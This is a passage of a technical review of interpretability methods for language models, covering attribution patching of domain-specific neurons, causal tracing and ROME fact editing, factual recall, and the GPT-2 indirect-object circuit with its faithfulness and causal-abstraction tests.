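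Le and Li's method found more important neurons for English and Vietnamese, but not for Chinese. The neurons were also less specific than the term "language-specific" suggests. Removing the English ones lowered the Vietnamese score by 9.1 points, nearly as much as it lowered the English score, and removing the Chinese ones harmed Vietnamese the most.

Activation patching measures a unit's effect more directly, but testing each unit separately would require a run of the model for every one, and a large model has over a million neurons. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, used it on pairs of problems that differ slightly but have different answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". The score for each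 neuron is:

attribution = (activation on original − activation on alternative) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the model's preference for the correct answer changes with the neuron's activation.

| Neuron | Activation for "keys" | Activation for "key" | Gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

Neuron A is the most active, but it responds equally to both nouns. Neuron B responds differently to the two nouns, but it doesn't affect the choice of verb. Only neuron C both distinguishes the nouns and affects the verb, and it gets the highest score although it is the least active. A localiser that used only the difference in activation could easily select B.

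The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly with a neuron's activation. Suppose that raising a neuron's activation above 5 has no further effect, and that its activation is 8 on the original problem and 2 on the alternative. Replacing the 8 with the 2 would change the output, but the gradient at 8 is zero, so the estimated effect is also zero. Hanna and colleagues reduced this error by averaging the gradient at several points between the two inputs.

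### Separate neurons for separate domains

Han and colleagues applied attribution patching to 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks covered language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning, which correspond to four networks in the human brain. For each task, they selected the 0.1% of MLP neurons with the highest attribution scores. They measured the overlap between two tasks by dividing the number of neurons in both sets by the number in either.

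Average overlap was 12.9% between tasks in the same domain and 3.0% between tasks in different domains. On this measure, two sets of 1,000 neurons overlap by 13% if they have about 230 neurons in common. An algorithm sorted the tasks into four groups by overlap alone, and the groups largely matched the four domains.

The team then disrupted the neurons for one task while the model performed another, giving them the activations they would have had on the alternative version of the second problem. Accuracy fell by 25.9 points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not. This method avoids abnormal activations, but it also gives the model evidence for the wrong answer. In one model, disrupting formal-reasoning neurons in this way lowered accuracy on other formal tasks by 32.9 points, while replacing their activations with averages lowered it by 8.0 points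 and zeroing them by 6.2. The difference between domains appeared with all three methods, but the larger drops from the first method overstate how much accuracy the model loses when it only lacks these neurons.

The separation between domains was clearest for language. Disrupting language neurons lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than 0.5 points on tasks in other domains. Disrupting social reasoning neurons lowered accuracy by 7.9 points on other social reasoning tasks and by 2.0 points on tasks in other domains, but this difference was not statistically significant.

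These models could still reason without their language neurons, whereas the models that AlKhamissi and colleagues tested could do nothing without theirs, probably because the two teams selected different kinds of units. Units that distinguish sentences from non-words may be needed to read a question at all. A neuron that helps a model choose between "is" and "are" matters for grammatical form, but the model can add two numbers without it.

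Tasks in the same domain also tend to use similar words, which could create overlap without any shared reasoning. Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2, a much weaker model, and found that only language stood apart from the other domains. This is limited evidence, because GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer to both versions of a reasoning problem, so there was little reasoning for the method to locate. As a stronger control, the team grouped the tasks by the similarity of their prompts' wording, using four measures. None of these groupings matched the domains nearly as well as the grouping based on neurons did.

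### Why two studies of the same question differ

Hanna and colleagues had also looked for a division between language and other abilities, but found a much weaker one. They studied five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Their formal tasks tested the form of language, such as agreement and the plurals of invented words. Their functional tasks also required other abilities, such as knowing capital cities or keeping track of objects. For each task, they found the smallest circuit that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance.

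The median overlap was 0.15 between circuits for two formal tasks, 0.11 between circuits for two functional tasks, and 0.11 between a formal and a functional circuit. Thus even the circuits for tasks about the form of language shared little, and the models had no single language region like the one neuroscientists describe in people.

Part of the difference could come from which components each study compared. Hanna and colleagues mainly compared connections between whole attention heads and MLP blocks. Every MLP block appeared in every circuit, so two tasks that used entirely different neurons in the same block would look alike. Han and colleagues looked inside the blocks. This can't be the whole explanation, because Hanna and colleagues repeated their analysis with individual units and still found little overlap between formal tasks. But those units were the numbers that a head or block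 sends to the residual stream, not the neurons inside an MLP block.

The number of parts selected probably matters more. A circuit has to include nearly everything a task needs, whereas Han and colleagues selected only the neurons with the strongest effects. Their results change a great deal as they include more neurons.

| Neurons selected for each task | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Ratio |
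|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 |

At a threshold of 5%, the ratio is about the same as the 0.15 to 0.11 that Hanna and colleagues found. Larger sets overlap more by chance, but two random sets of 5% would overlap by only 2.6%, so most of the 10.2% overlap must have another cause. Tasks in different domains seem to share many neurons with moderate effects, while the neurons with the strongest effects are more specialised. Changing the threshold can therefore make the same model look more or less modular.

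The choice of tasks also affects the average overlap. Han and colleagues used eight language tasks, which form 28 pairs. Three of those pairs compare different versions of determiner–noun agreement. If, hypothetically, those three pairs overlapped by 60% and the other 25 by 4%, the average would be 10%, close to the 9.9% that the team reports for language. Kryvosheieva and colleagues did find that units for determiner–noun agreement overlap far more than units for most other parts of grammar. Hanna and colleagues chose more varied formal tasks. When they compared two nearly identical tasks, naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country, the overlap rose to 0.43.

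The two studies agree more about what the parts can do than about which parts they are. Hanna and colleagues ran each circuit on the other tasks and measured how much of the model's performance it preserved. The median was 0.11 for pairs of formal tasks and 0.14 for pairs of functional tasks, but 0.05 or less for mixed pairs. These figures are low, but when the team grouped the tasks by which circuits could perform them, the formal tasks formed a separate cluster. Two circuits can share few connections but still share the most important ones, which a count of shared connections would not reveal.

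### What a map of domains leaves open

Agreement on which neurons belong to language would not explain how the model uses them. To choose "are" after "The keys on the table", a model might detect that "keys" is plural, carry that information past "table", and then raise the scores of plural verbs. Neurons for all three steps could belong to the language domain, and an overlap of 12.9% between two tasks doesn't show which steps the tasks share. Han and colleagues also measured each neuron only at the last token before the answer, so they would have missed a neuron that was active only earlier, such as at "keys".

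The same map is compatible with different procedures. One model might make the verb agree with the subject of the sentence, and another with the nearest noun. Both would choose the right verb after "The actresses", and both could use neurons that respond to plural nouns. They would choose different verbs after "The keys on the table", so such sentences can help distinguish the procedures.

Theory of mind presents the same problem. Suppose Anna leaves her keys in a bowl and goes out, and Ben moves them to a drawer. A model could predict where Anna will look by tracking what she believes, or by finding the last place the story mentioned before she left. If Ben then phones Anna and tells her about the drawer, only tracking her beliefs gives the right answer.

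Copying activations from one story to another could test for such a record more directly. In a second story, Anna leaves the keys in a box and Ben moves them to a shelf. Researchers can copy the activations of the units they think hold Anna's belief from this story into the first. If they are right, the model should now answer that Anna will look in the box, but still answer that the keys are in the drawer. If both answers change, the units hold more than her belief.

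## Stored facts: when causal localisation does not say where to edit

A language model that completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle" learned that fact in training and stores it somewhere in its weights. Researchers who think they know which weights store it can edit them and check whether the model now puts the Space Needle in Paris. Later experiments showed that a successful edit is only weak evidence that they found the right place.

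### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching that damages a prompt with noise instead of using a second prompt. It takes three runs. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and the researchers save every internal state. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent the subject, "Space Needle", as it enters the first layer, so the model usually loses the answer. In the third run they add the noise again but restore one state, at one token and one layer, to its clean value. They then compare the probability of the right answer across the runs:

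total effect = P(Seattle, clean) − P(Seattle, corrupted)

indirect effect = P(Seattle, corrupted with one state restored) − P(Seattle, corrupted)

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". The probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run, a total effect of 0.922. If restoring some state raised the probability to 0.462, that state's indirect effect would be 0.461, half the total.

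Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. States near the end of the network, at the last token of the prompt, also had large effects, as expected, because the model's prediction is computed from them.

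Restoring MLP outputs at the earlier site recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. The team then restored early states while holding the MLP blocks at that token to their corrupted values. The states in the lowest layers lost their effect, so that effect must pass through later MLP blocks. Holding the attention outputs to their corrupted values made no comparable difference.

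From this, Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLP blocks store facts. Each block receives an encoding of the subject and adds properties of that subject to the residual stream, and attention in the upper layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle blocks could hold any fact.

### Editing one fact with ROME

The team built an editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), to test the proposal. ROME treats the second weight matrix of an MLP block, W, as a memory that turns keys into values. The key, k, is the list of activations inside the block at the subject's last token, and the value, v = Wk, is what the block adds to the residual stream.

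ROME first computes the subject's key, k\*. It then searches for a value, v\*, that would make the model answer "Paris" without changing its general description of the Space Needle. Finally it changes the matrix:

new W = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ ÷ ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C describes which keys are common in ordinary text, and the formula uses it to disturb other memories as little as possible. In the simplest case, C has no effect, keys have two numbers, and the Space Needle's key is (1, 0). The update then adds the change v\* − Wk\* multiplied by the first number of the incoming key. The Space Needle gets the whole change, a subject with key (0, 1) gets none, and one with key (0.5, 0.5) gets half.

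In tests on 7,500 false facts, the edited GPT-2 XL always gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one when prompted with the original wording, and it did so for 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects that should not have changed, the right answer had the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reduced that figure to 40.4%.

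Edits generalised best when made at the subject's last token, around layer 18, close to the site found by tracing. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they understood how the model stores facts, as well as where. But they had compared averages over many facts. If tracing locates individual facts, editing a fact should work best in the layer where tracing finds it.

### Tracing and editing compared fact by fact

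Hase and colleagues checked this with 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, completed correctly. ROME normally edits layer 6 of this model, and a related method, MEMIT, spreads its change over several nearby layers. For many facts the tracing effect peaked elsewhere, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but the edits still worked.

They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. At layer 6, the correlation between this score and the tracing effect was −0.13, so edits tended to work very slightly worse where tracing found more information. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. They also used regression to predict the score across layers, with R² as the share of the variation in scores that a prediction accounts for.

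| Information used to predict edit success | R² |
|---|---|
| Which layer the researchers edited | 0.947 |
| Tracing effect at that layer | 0.016 |
| Both | 0.948 |

ROME averaged 99% at layer 6 and over 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so most of the 0.947 probably comes from the last layer's poor results. Edits at the other layers nearly always succeeded, which left little variation for tracing to explain.

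Other tests in the same work make that a weak defence of tracing. Success on paraphrases varied more, and adding tracing to the layer raised R² there from 0.279 to 0.303. The team also selected 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, since a mismatch should matter most for these facts. Adding tracing raised R² only from 0.927 to 0.929. Locating facts by zeroing activations instead of restoring them did no better.

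Inserting a false fact may have been the wrong task to compare with tracing, so Hase and colleagues tried four other editing problems, each with ROME, MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning. The table uses their prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", and its last column gives the largest improvement in R² from tracing with any of the four methods.

| Problem | Aim of the edit | Largest gain in R² |
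|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | Make "Sweden" likely | 0.002 |
| Tracing Reversal | Make the answer from the corrupted run likely | 0.015 |
| Fact Erasure | Make "Spain" unlikely | 0.003 |
| Fact Amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 0.011 |
| Fact Forcing | Make "Spain" likely although noise hides the subject | 0.032 |

Fact Forcing copies the conditions of causal tracing: the model sees a noisy subject, and the experimenter has to supply the missing information. Tracing did help here, and with fine-tuning of five layers R² rose from 0.634 to 0.666. Even so, always editing an early-to-middle layer would work better than using the traces to choose a layer. In practice, nobody needs to force facts onto noisy prompts.

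### How an edit can override a fact stored elsewhere

Hase and colleagues think that tracing and editing concern different questions. Tracing finds where information about the answer is present during a run. Because layers add to a shared residual stream, the place where a change would alter the answer can be somewhere else.

Suppose that layers 16 and 17 each add 4 points to the model's preference for "Seattle" over "Paris", and that layer 6 adds nothing. Tracing would identify layers 16 and 17. But an edit that makes layer 6 contribute −12 would lower the total from 8 to −4 and change the model's output to "Paris", even though layers 16 and 17 are unchanged.

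In a real model, later layers also respond to what earlier ones write, so the sum is not this simple. Hase and colleagues find it surprising that where an edit enters matters so little. Their result is easier to reconcile with Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any middle layer could hold a fact. If that is right, an edit can work at many layers, and the fact's current location is a poor guide to choosing one.

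Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, show an edited fact behaving differently from a learned one. They converted GPT-2 XL's state after each layer into a ranking of possible next words. For "Elon Musk was born in", words connected with South Africa first entered the top ten at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the answer to Germany, "Germany" already ranked first at layer 24. If the edit had only replaced the stored birthplace, the new answer should have appeared at about the same layer as the old one.

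Benz and colleagues also found that the traced location depends on the wording of the prompt. Three ways of asking for the Eiffel Tower's city traced to layers 16, 12 and 20, and two prompts about the Space Needle traced to layers 18 and 14. These are a handful of examples in an old model, but they make it harder to claim that a particular layer holds a fact.

Causal tracing is still widely used. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes locating a fact and then editing it as a mainstream approach. Some researchers have tried to locate facts more precisely. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) argues that tracing concentrates on the subject and neglects the relation, so editing one fact about a subject can also change the model's answers to other questions about it. Its method selects individual neurons, and in three models it left unrelated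 facts unchanged more often than ROME and MEMIT did. This result supports using the method for editing, but it does not settle whether those neurons store the fact.

### Editing at random locations

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested how much a successful edit proves about localisation. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, rather than the storage of single facts. Following earlier work, they trained a classifier on each head's activations to distinguish true answers from false ones, and chose the 16 heads whose classifiers were most accurate. The earlier work had made the model more truthful by shifting these heads' activations towards their average for true answers.

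Shifting the 16 chosen heads worked much better than shifting 16 random ones, which often had no noticeable effect. This initially seemed to support the localisation, but the choice of heads and the size and direction of the shift came from the same activations. A head where the classifier did badly would also get a badly estimated shift, and might fail for that reason alone.

Wang and Veitch therefore used training to search for the best edit at each set of heads. At the chosen heads, the best edit made answers about as truthful and informative as training across all the heads did. The best edit at a random set of 16 heads often worked just as well. They then tried editing 24 randomly picked heads one at a time, and 5 of these single-head edits worked as well as training across all the heads. The classifier had not been especially accurate at any of those five heads.

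So an edit can succeed completely at a place with no special connection to the behaviour. Truthfulness is a broad trait, and there may be more ways to induce it than to change one fact, but ROME similarly succeeds in editing facts at nearly every layer of GPT-J. Anyone who offers an edit as evidence of localisation should at least show that equally well-optimised edits fail elsewhere.

### Facts planted in known weights

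None of these experiments could check whether the location it found was correct, because nobody knows where a normally trained model stores a fact. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing the location in advance. They continued training models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on text that included personal details of invented people, such as phone numbers. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own randomly scattered 5% of the weights available for the experiment. Text about a group could change only that group's weights.

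Boglioni and colleagues used these models to test unlearning methods, which try to remove particular information from a trained model. Current methods were good at stopping the model from giving the information, but they mostly changed the wrong weights, and attackers could recover it. Even a simple method removed the information much more durably when it was aimed at the right weights.

Location can therefore matter a great deal for deleting a fact, even if it hardly matters for overriding one. Hase and colleagues' erasure test could not have shown this, because it measured only how unlikely the answer became, and an override can make an answer unlikely while the original fact remains in the model. It is less clear how far the result extends to facts learned in normal training, which does not confine a fact to a chosen set of weights.

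### Three steps of recall

The traces of GPT-2 XL showed MLP blocks acting on the subject and attention acting near the end, which is consistent with more than one way of producing an answer. Given "Beats Music is owned by", the MLP blocks might look up only "Apple", or they might collect many facts about Beats Music for a later step to choose from.

The word order favours the second possibility. In these models a token receives information only from earlier tokens, so whatever the model retrieves at "Music", before it processes "owned", cannot depend on the question. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, blocked the flow of information between tokens in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J to work out how the models recall facts. They divided recall into three steps.

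| Step | Where it mostly happens | Effect of blocking it |
|---|---|---|
| Enrich the subject with many attributes | Early MLP blocks, at the subject's last token | Zeroing early MLP blocks removes about 88% of the related words |
| Pass the relation to the end of the prompt | Attention from the last token to words outside the subject | The answer's probability falls by 35–45% |
| Extract the attribute that fits the relation | Attention from the last token to the subject, in higher layers | The answer's probability falls by up to 60% |

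Geva and colleagues measured enrichment by converting the state at the subject's last token into a ranking of words and comparing the top 50 with Wikipedia passages about the subject. For "Iron Man", the top words included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top words were related to the subject by this measure.

When attention extracted the right answer, that answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's state, but first in what attention passed to the end of the prompt. Attention was therefore selecting the answer, rather than copying a finished result as Meng and colleagues had described. If selection depends on enrichment, extraction should succeed less often when attention receives the subject's state from an early layer. In that test, the rate of successful extraction fell by up to half.

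This decomposition also shows that MLP blocks are not the only place where the model stores facts. For about 30% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL, the weights of some attention head themselves linked the subject with the answer. The account is incomplete, since attention ranked the final answer first in at least one layer for only 68.2% of the prompts. Reading internal states as words is also an approximation, especially in early layers. But unlike the claim that layer 15 stores the fact, the decomposition lets an experimenter predict what should fail when they block each step.

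### Recall in newer models

Work since 2025 has kept the idea of subject enrichment but found that the details vary. Choe, Cho and colleagues repeated the tracing experiments on several model families in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025). GPT and LLaMA models showed the familiar effect in early MLP blocks. In small Qwen models and a DeepSeek model derived from Qwen, restoring early attention had the larger effect.

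The methods gave conflicting results for these Qwen-based models. Choe and colleagues severed the same attention layers by holding them at their corrupted values while restoring a state, and this hardly reduced the effect. When they then zeroed the output of five layers at a time, attention again appeared to matter more. They concluded that severing had failed to suppress attention properly. That may be right, but the results could also conflict because other components take over when these attention layers are severed.

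Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found the early MLP site in a larger Qwen model, with attention as a secondary contributor. They also found it in diffusion language models, which fill in masked words using the text on both sides instead of writing from left to right. The best layers for editing overlapped with the layers identified by tracing but did not match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose where to edit by testing the layers directly.

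The two kinds of model shared a site but did not necessarily produce the fact in the same way. Edits worked in both when the answer was a single token. With longer answers, they failed much more often in the diffusion models, which pass through states where only part of the answer is filled in. Including those states when computing the edit, without changing its location, prevented many of these failures.

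The most detailed recent study of the enrichment step suggests that it is a mistake to ask which layer a fact belongs to. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) examined 2,000 facts in each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they looked for the smallest set of layers that had to process "Angela Merkel" for the model to answer "German". At all the other layers along the way, they replaced the model's internal state for "Angela Merkel" with its state for "Bill Gates", which would lead to the answer "English".

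On average, Llama had finished the necessary work on the name by about layer 5 and Qwen by about layer 8. Almost every fact needed several layers. A third of the paths in Llama and more than three quarters in Qwen skipped at least one layer. When the search continued into higher layers, it found a different set of layers that also produced the answer for about 80% of facts in both models. These alternatives were longer and ended much deeper in the network.

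Hochman and colleagues use this to explain why localising a fact does not always show where to edit it. If recall requires a series of transformations, an edit can succeed by changing any one that is necessary, whether or not that layer stores the fact. Their alternative paths also show that there may be more than one way to make an edit. They caution that these paths appear under intervention, and that the model may never use them without it.

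Recall can also extend beyond a single prediction. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that this helps them retrieve facts even when a question needs no real deduction. One reason seems to be that recalling related facts first makes the answer easier to reach. Gemini 2.5 Flash still recalled more answers when it was given those related facts with its reasoning switched off. Tracing the final prediction would miss this earlier recall, because the model has already written the helpful facts into its own prompt.

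## Indirect objects in GPT-2: dividing a task into subtasks and testing the division

A fact can take several routes through a language model, so it is hard to tell which parts store it. A task whose answer is already in the prompt should be easier to analyze. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) divides such a task into subtasks and assigns each one to particular attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 heads.

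Their prompts resemble "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary", the indirect object of "gave". GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one in 99.3% of such prompts. The scores differed by 3.56 on average, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". Researchers still use the task as a test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because the model sometimes fails, and reports 79.7% accuracy. (The 99.3% counts only whether "Mary" beat "John".)

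### From the repeated name to the answer

The proposed algorithm is to find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues attribute most of this work to 26 attention heads in seven classes. Each head compares a query from the current token with a key from each token so far, attends more to the tokens that match better, and copies values from them.

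| Subtask | Class and number of heads | What the heads do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the repeated name | Previous-token (2) | At "went", record that the token before it was "John" |
| | Duplicate-token (3) | At the second "John", attend to the first |
| | Induction (4) | At the second "John", attend to "went" |
| Suppress it | S-inhibition (4) | At the final "to", attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
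| Copy the other name | Name mover (3) | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| | Negative name mover (2) | Lower the score of "Mary" |
| | Backup name mover (8) | Copy "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

The S stands for "subject". Induction heads usually help a model continue a repeated sequence by finding what followed a token the last time it appeared. Here their output mainly marks where "John" appeared before. The negative name movers make the right answer less likely, perhaps because hedging lowers the training loss when the model is wrong.

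### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching cannot establish the links between these heads, because changing one head's output also affects every later component that takes it as input. Wang and colleagues developed path patching, which isolates one link at a time.

The method uses a second prompt with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". The experimenter runs both prompts and saves the activations. They then rerun the original prompt, replacing the output of one head, the sender, with its output from the second prompt. They hold all other heads at their original outputs and record the input the receiver gets. Finally, they run the original prompt again, replacing only the receiver's input with the recorded one. If the score difference falls sharply, the link between sender and receiver carries information the task needs.

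The team worked backwards from the answer. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 (counting from 0) caused large falls when the final scores were the receiver, and the team called these heads name movers. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 stood out when the name movers' queries were the receiver. The values of those four heads depended on the duplicate-token and induction heads, and the keys of the induction heads depended on the previous-token heads.

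A link between two heads shows that one affects the other but not what information it passes on, so the heads' roles needed separate tests. To check that name movers copy names, the team passed names through the weights that determine what a head copies. The same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The main duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads also showed their expected attention patterns on repeated sequences of random tokens.

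The S-inhibition heads could have been passing on the repeated name or its position. Wang and colleagues separated the two by replacing these heads' outputs with their outputs on altered sentences. The table gives the resulting score difference, which is negative when the model prefers the wrong name.

| Name information | Original position | Inverted position |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
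| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

This is a factorial design, and the effects of position and name are nearly additive. Position matters more than twice as much as the name, so "suppress John" describes the second subtask slightly misleadingly, and "ignore the name in second place" is closer. Knowing that the S-inhibition heads were active, or even that the task needed them, would not have revealed that position matters more.

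### Backup heads

When the team removed all three name movers at once, the score difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. The team called the eight with the largest effects backup name movers. Four of them normally behave much like name movers, while the others attend to both names equally or to "John". One of the negative heads also began to help. Wang and colleagues suspect that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, is the cause, but they did not test this.

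Backup heads make single ablations misleading because an ablation measures a head's direct effect together with the response of everything after it. Suppose a head contributes 3.0 points to the score difference, and later heads restore 2.8 points when it is missing. Ablating the head lowers the score difference by only 0.2, which makes the head look unimportant. Path patching gives 3.0 because it holds the later heads fixed.

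Faster estimates can produce larger errors. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, studied such errors in attribution patching, the gradient-based approximation. If attribution patching overestimated the compensation in this example by 7%, the estimated total would be 3.0 − 2.996 = 0.004, a fiftieth of the true 0.2. To correct this, they repeat the estimate while blocking the gradient through one layer at a time, so that the two effects no longer cancel.

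### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues tested their circuit against three criteria. F(M) is the average score difference for the whole model, and F(C) is the same quantity when the output of every head outside the circuit is replaced by its average over sentences with three unrelated names. K is any set of heads in the circuit, and v is a single head.

faithfulness gap = |F(M) − F(C)|

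incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

minimality score of v = |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

The faithfulness gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's score difference. A simpler circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backup and negative heads, among others, had a smaller gap of 0.1. A circuit can therefore reproduce the behaviour while omitting parts that the model would use if others failed.

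The completeness test is meant to catch such omissions. If a model has two independent routes to an answer and the circuit contains only one, removing that route from both stops the circuit but not the model. The 26-head circuit did well on this test when the team removed random sets of heads or whole classes, while the simpler circuit did badly. But a search for the most damaging sets found some that combined heads from several classes and gave an incompleteness of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original effect. These results show that the decomposition is missing something, but the mixed sets give little indication of what it is.

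Minimality requires each head to matter once some suitable set K of other heads has been removed. All 26 heads passed, some barely. Removing one duplicate-token head after the other two had been removed lowered the score difference from 1.90 to 0.60, while removing one of the backup heads lowered it only from 0.45 to 0.41.

The criteria also do not assess the MLP blocks, which stayed active throughout. Removing all of them except the first made the model score the wrong name higher than the correct one by 1.1. The MLP blocks evidently contribute to the task in some way that the three steps do not describe.

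### How the ablation changes the score

The 87% figure depends on the method used to disable the rest of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* re-evaluates the circuit with several reasonable methods. Cutting individual connections, which matches the circuit's definition better than disabling whole heads, gave a median score well over 100%. Scores were lower when replacement activations came from single prompts instead of averages, and when ablation covered every token instead of selected ones. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit scored the wrong name higher.

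The result even depends on whether the scores are averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's score differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 ÷ 2.05, or 98%. Dividing first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average 538%.

Part of this sensitivity is legitimate, because different ablations remove different information. Setting a head's output to zero removes even the information that a name should come next, while replacing it with an average preserves that information. A circuit found by zero ablation must therefore include the parts that establish that the next word is a name, but one found by mean ablation need not. Similarly, in a small transformer with a known program, one connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every prompt. Zeroing this connection breaks the program, but replacing its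 activation with one from another prompt has no effect. Three automatic circuit-finding methods seemed to make mistakes on this network until the correct answer was defined by the same kind of ablation that the methods used.

The variation between prompts is harder to dismiss. With the method held fixed, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit matches the model on average but often not on individual prompts.

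### Causal abstraction

All three criteria concern which heads belong to the circuit, so relabelling the subtasks would not change the results. Causal abstraction can be used to test the subtask labels.

The researcher first writes the hypothesis as a small causal model, with a variable for each intermediate result and a rule for computing it from earlier ones. They then align each variable with some part of the network. To test the alignment, they choose a base input and a source input, give the variable its source value while the causal model processes the base, and do the same to the aligned part of the network. If the hypothesis is right, the two outputs should agree. The share of agreements is the interchange-intervention accuracy, or IIA:

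IIA = (1/n) × Σ 1[N(b, Z ← Z(s)) = A(b, v ← v(s))]

N is the network, A is the causal model, and Z is the part of the network aligned with the variable v. The base input is b and the source input is s. The arrows mean "takes the value it has for s". The bracket equals 1 if the outputs match and 0 otherwise, and n is the number of pairs tested.

The two machines that report whether a sum is even illustrate this measure. System A adds the digits, and system B compares their parities. Suppose a researcher hypothesizes that the machine compares parities and aligns the first digit's parity with the two units that hold it in system B. With 3+5 as the base and 2+6 as the source, the causal model predicts "odd", and system B outputs "odd". System B matches the prediction for every other pair too, so its IIA is 100%. In system A, suppose the same two units represent a sum of 18. Swapping them almost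 never changes anything, so system A matches the prediction only when the two first digits have the same parity, and its IIA is about 50%.

Now suppose the researcher hypothesizes that the machine adds, and aligns the sum with the whole of P. Both systems then give the source's answer, as the causal model predicts, so both score 100%, even though system B never adds. Also requiring the state of P to determine the variable's value exposes the mistake. In system B, 3+5 and 1+1 leave P in the same state, so P cannot hold the sum.

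A variable need not occupy whole units, as the adding network with mixed units showed. Distributed alignment search therefore uses training to find the directions in a layer's activations that best match a variable. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) applied this method to the indirect-object task in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Their causal model has one intermediate variable, which records whether the repeated name came first in the sentence.

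At the final token, a single direction in the residual stream after layer 8 reached an IIA of 70%. IIA was about 11% just before that layer and 48% in the output of its attention heads, which include two of the four S-inhibition heads. This independently supports the second subtask. There is less support for assigning the subtask to individual heads, because no single head in the layer scored above 0% and the two S-inhibition heads together scored less than 20%. However, IIA counts only changed answers, so a head that supplies part of the signal can score zero.

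### A dormant direction

Training a direction to change the output can also find one that the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies a number x through three hidden units:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 2h₂ + h₃

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is 0 for every input. Only the third passes the number on. For an input of 1 the hidden state is (1, 0, 1), and for 5 it is (5, 0, 5). If we copy the state for 5 into the run for 1 only along the direction that combines the first two units equally, the hidden state becomes (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5, even though the swap didn't change the unit that carries the number.

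In GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues found a direction inside the layer-8 MLP block that seemed to carry the position of the repeated name. Swapping only the activation along that direction reduced the score difference by 46.7%, but swapping the block's entire activation increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the block's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same check: its effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

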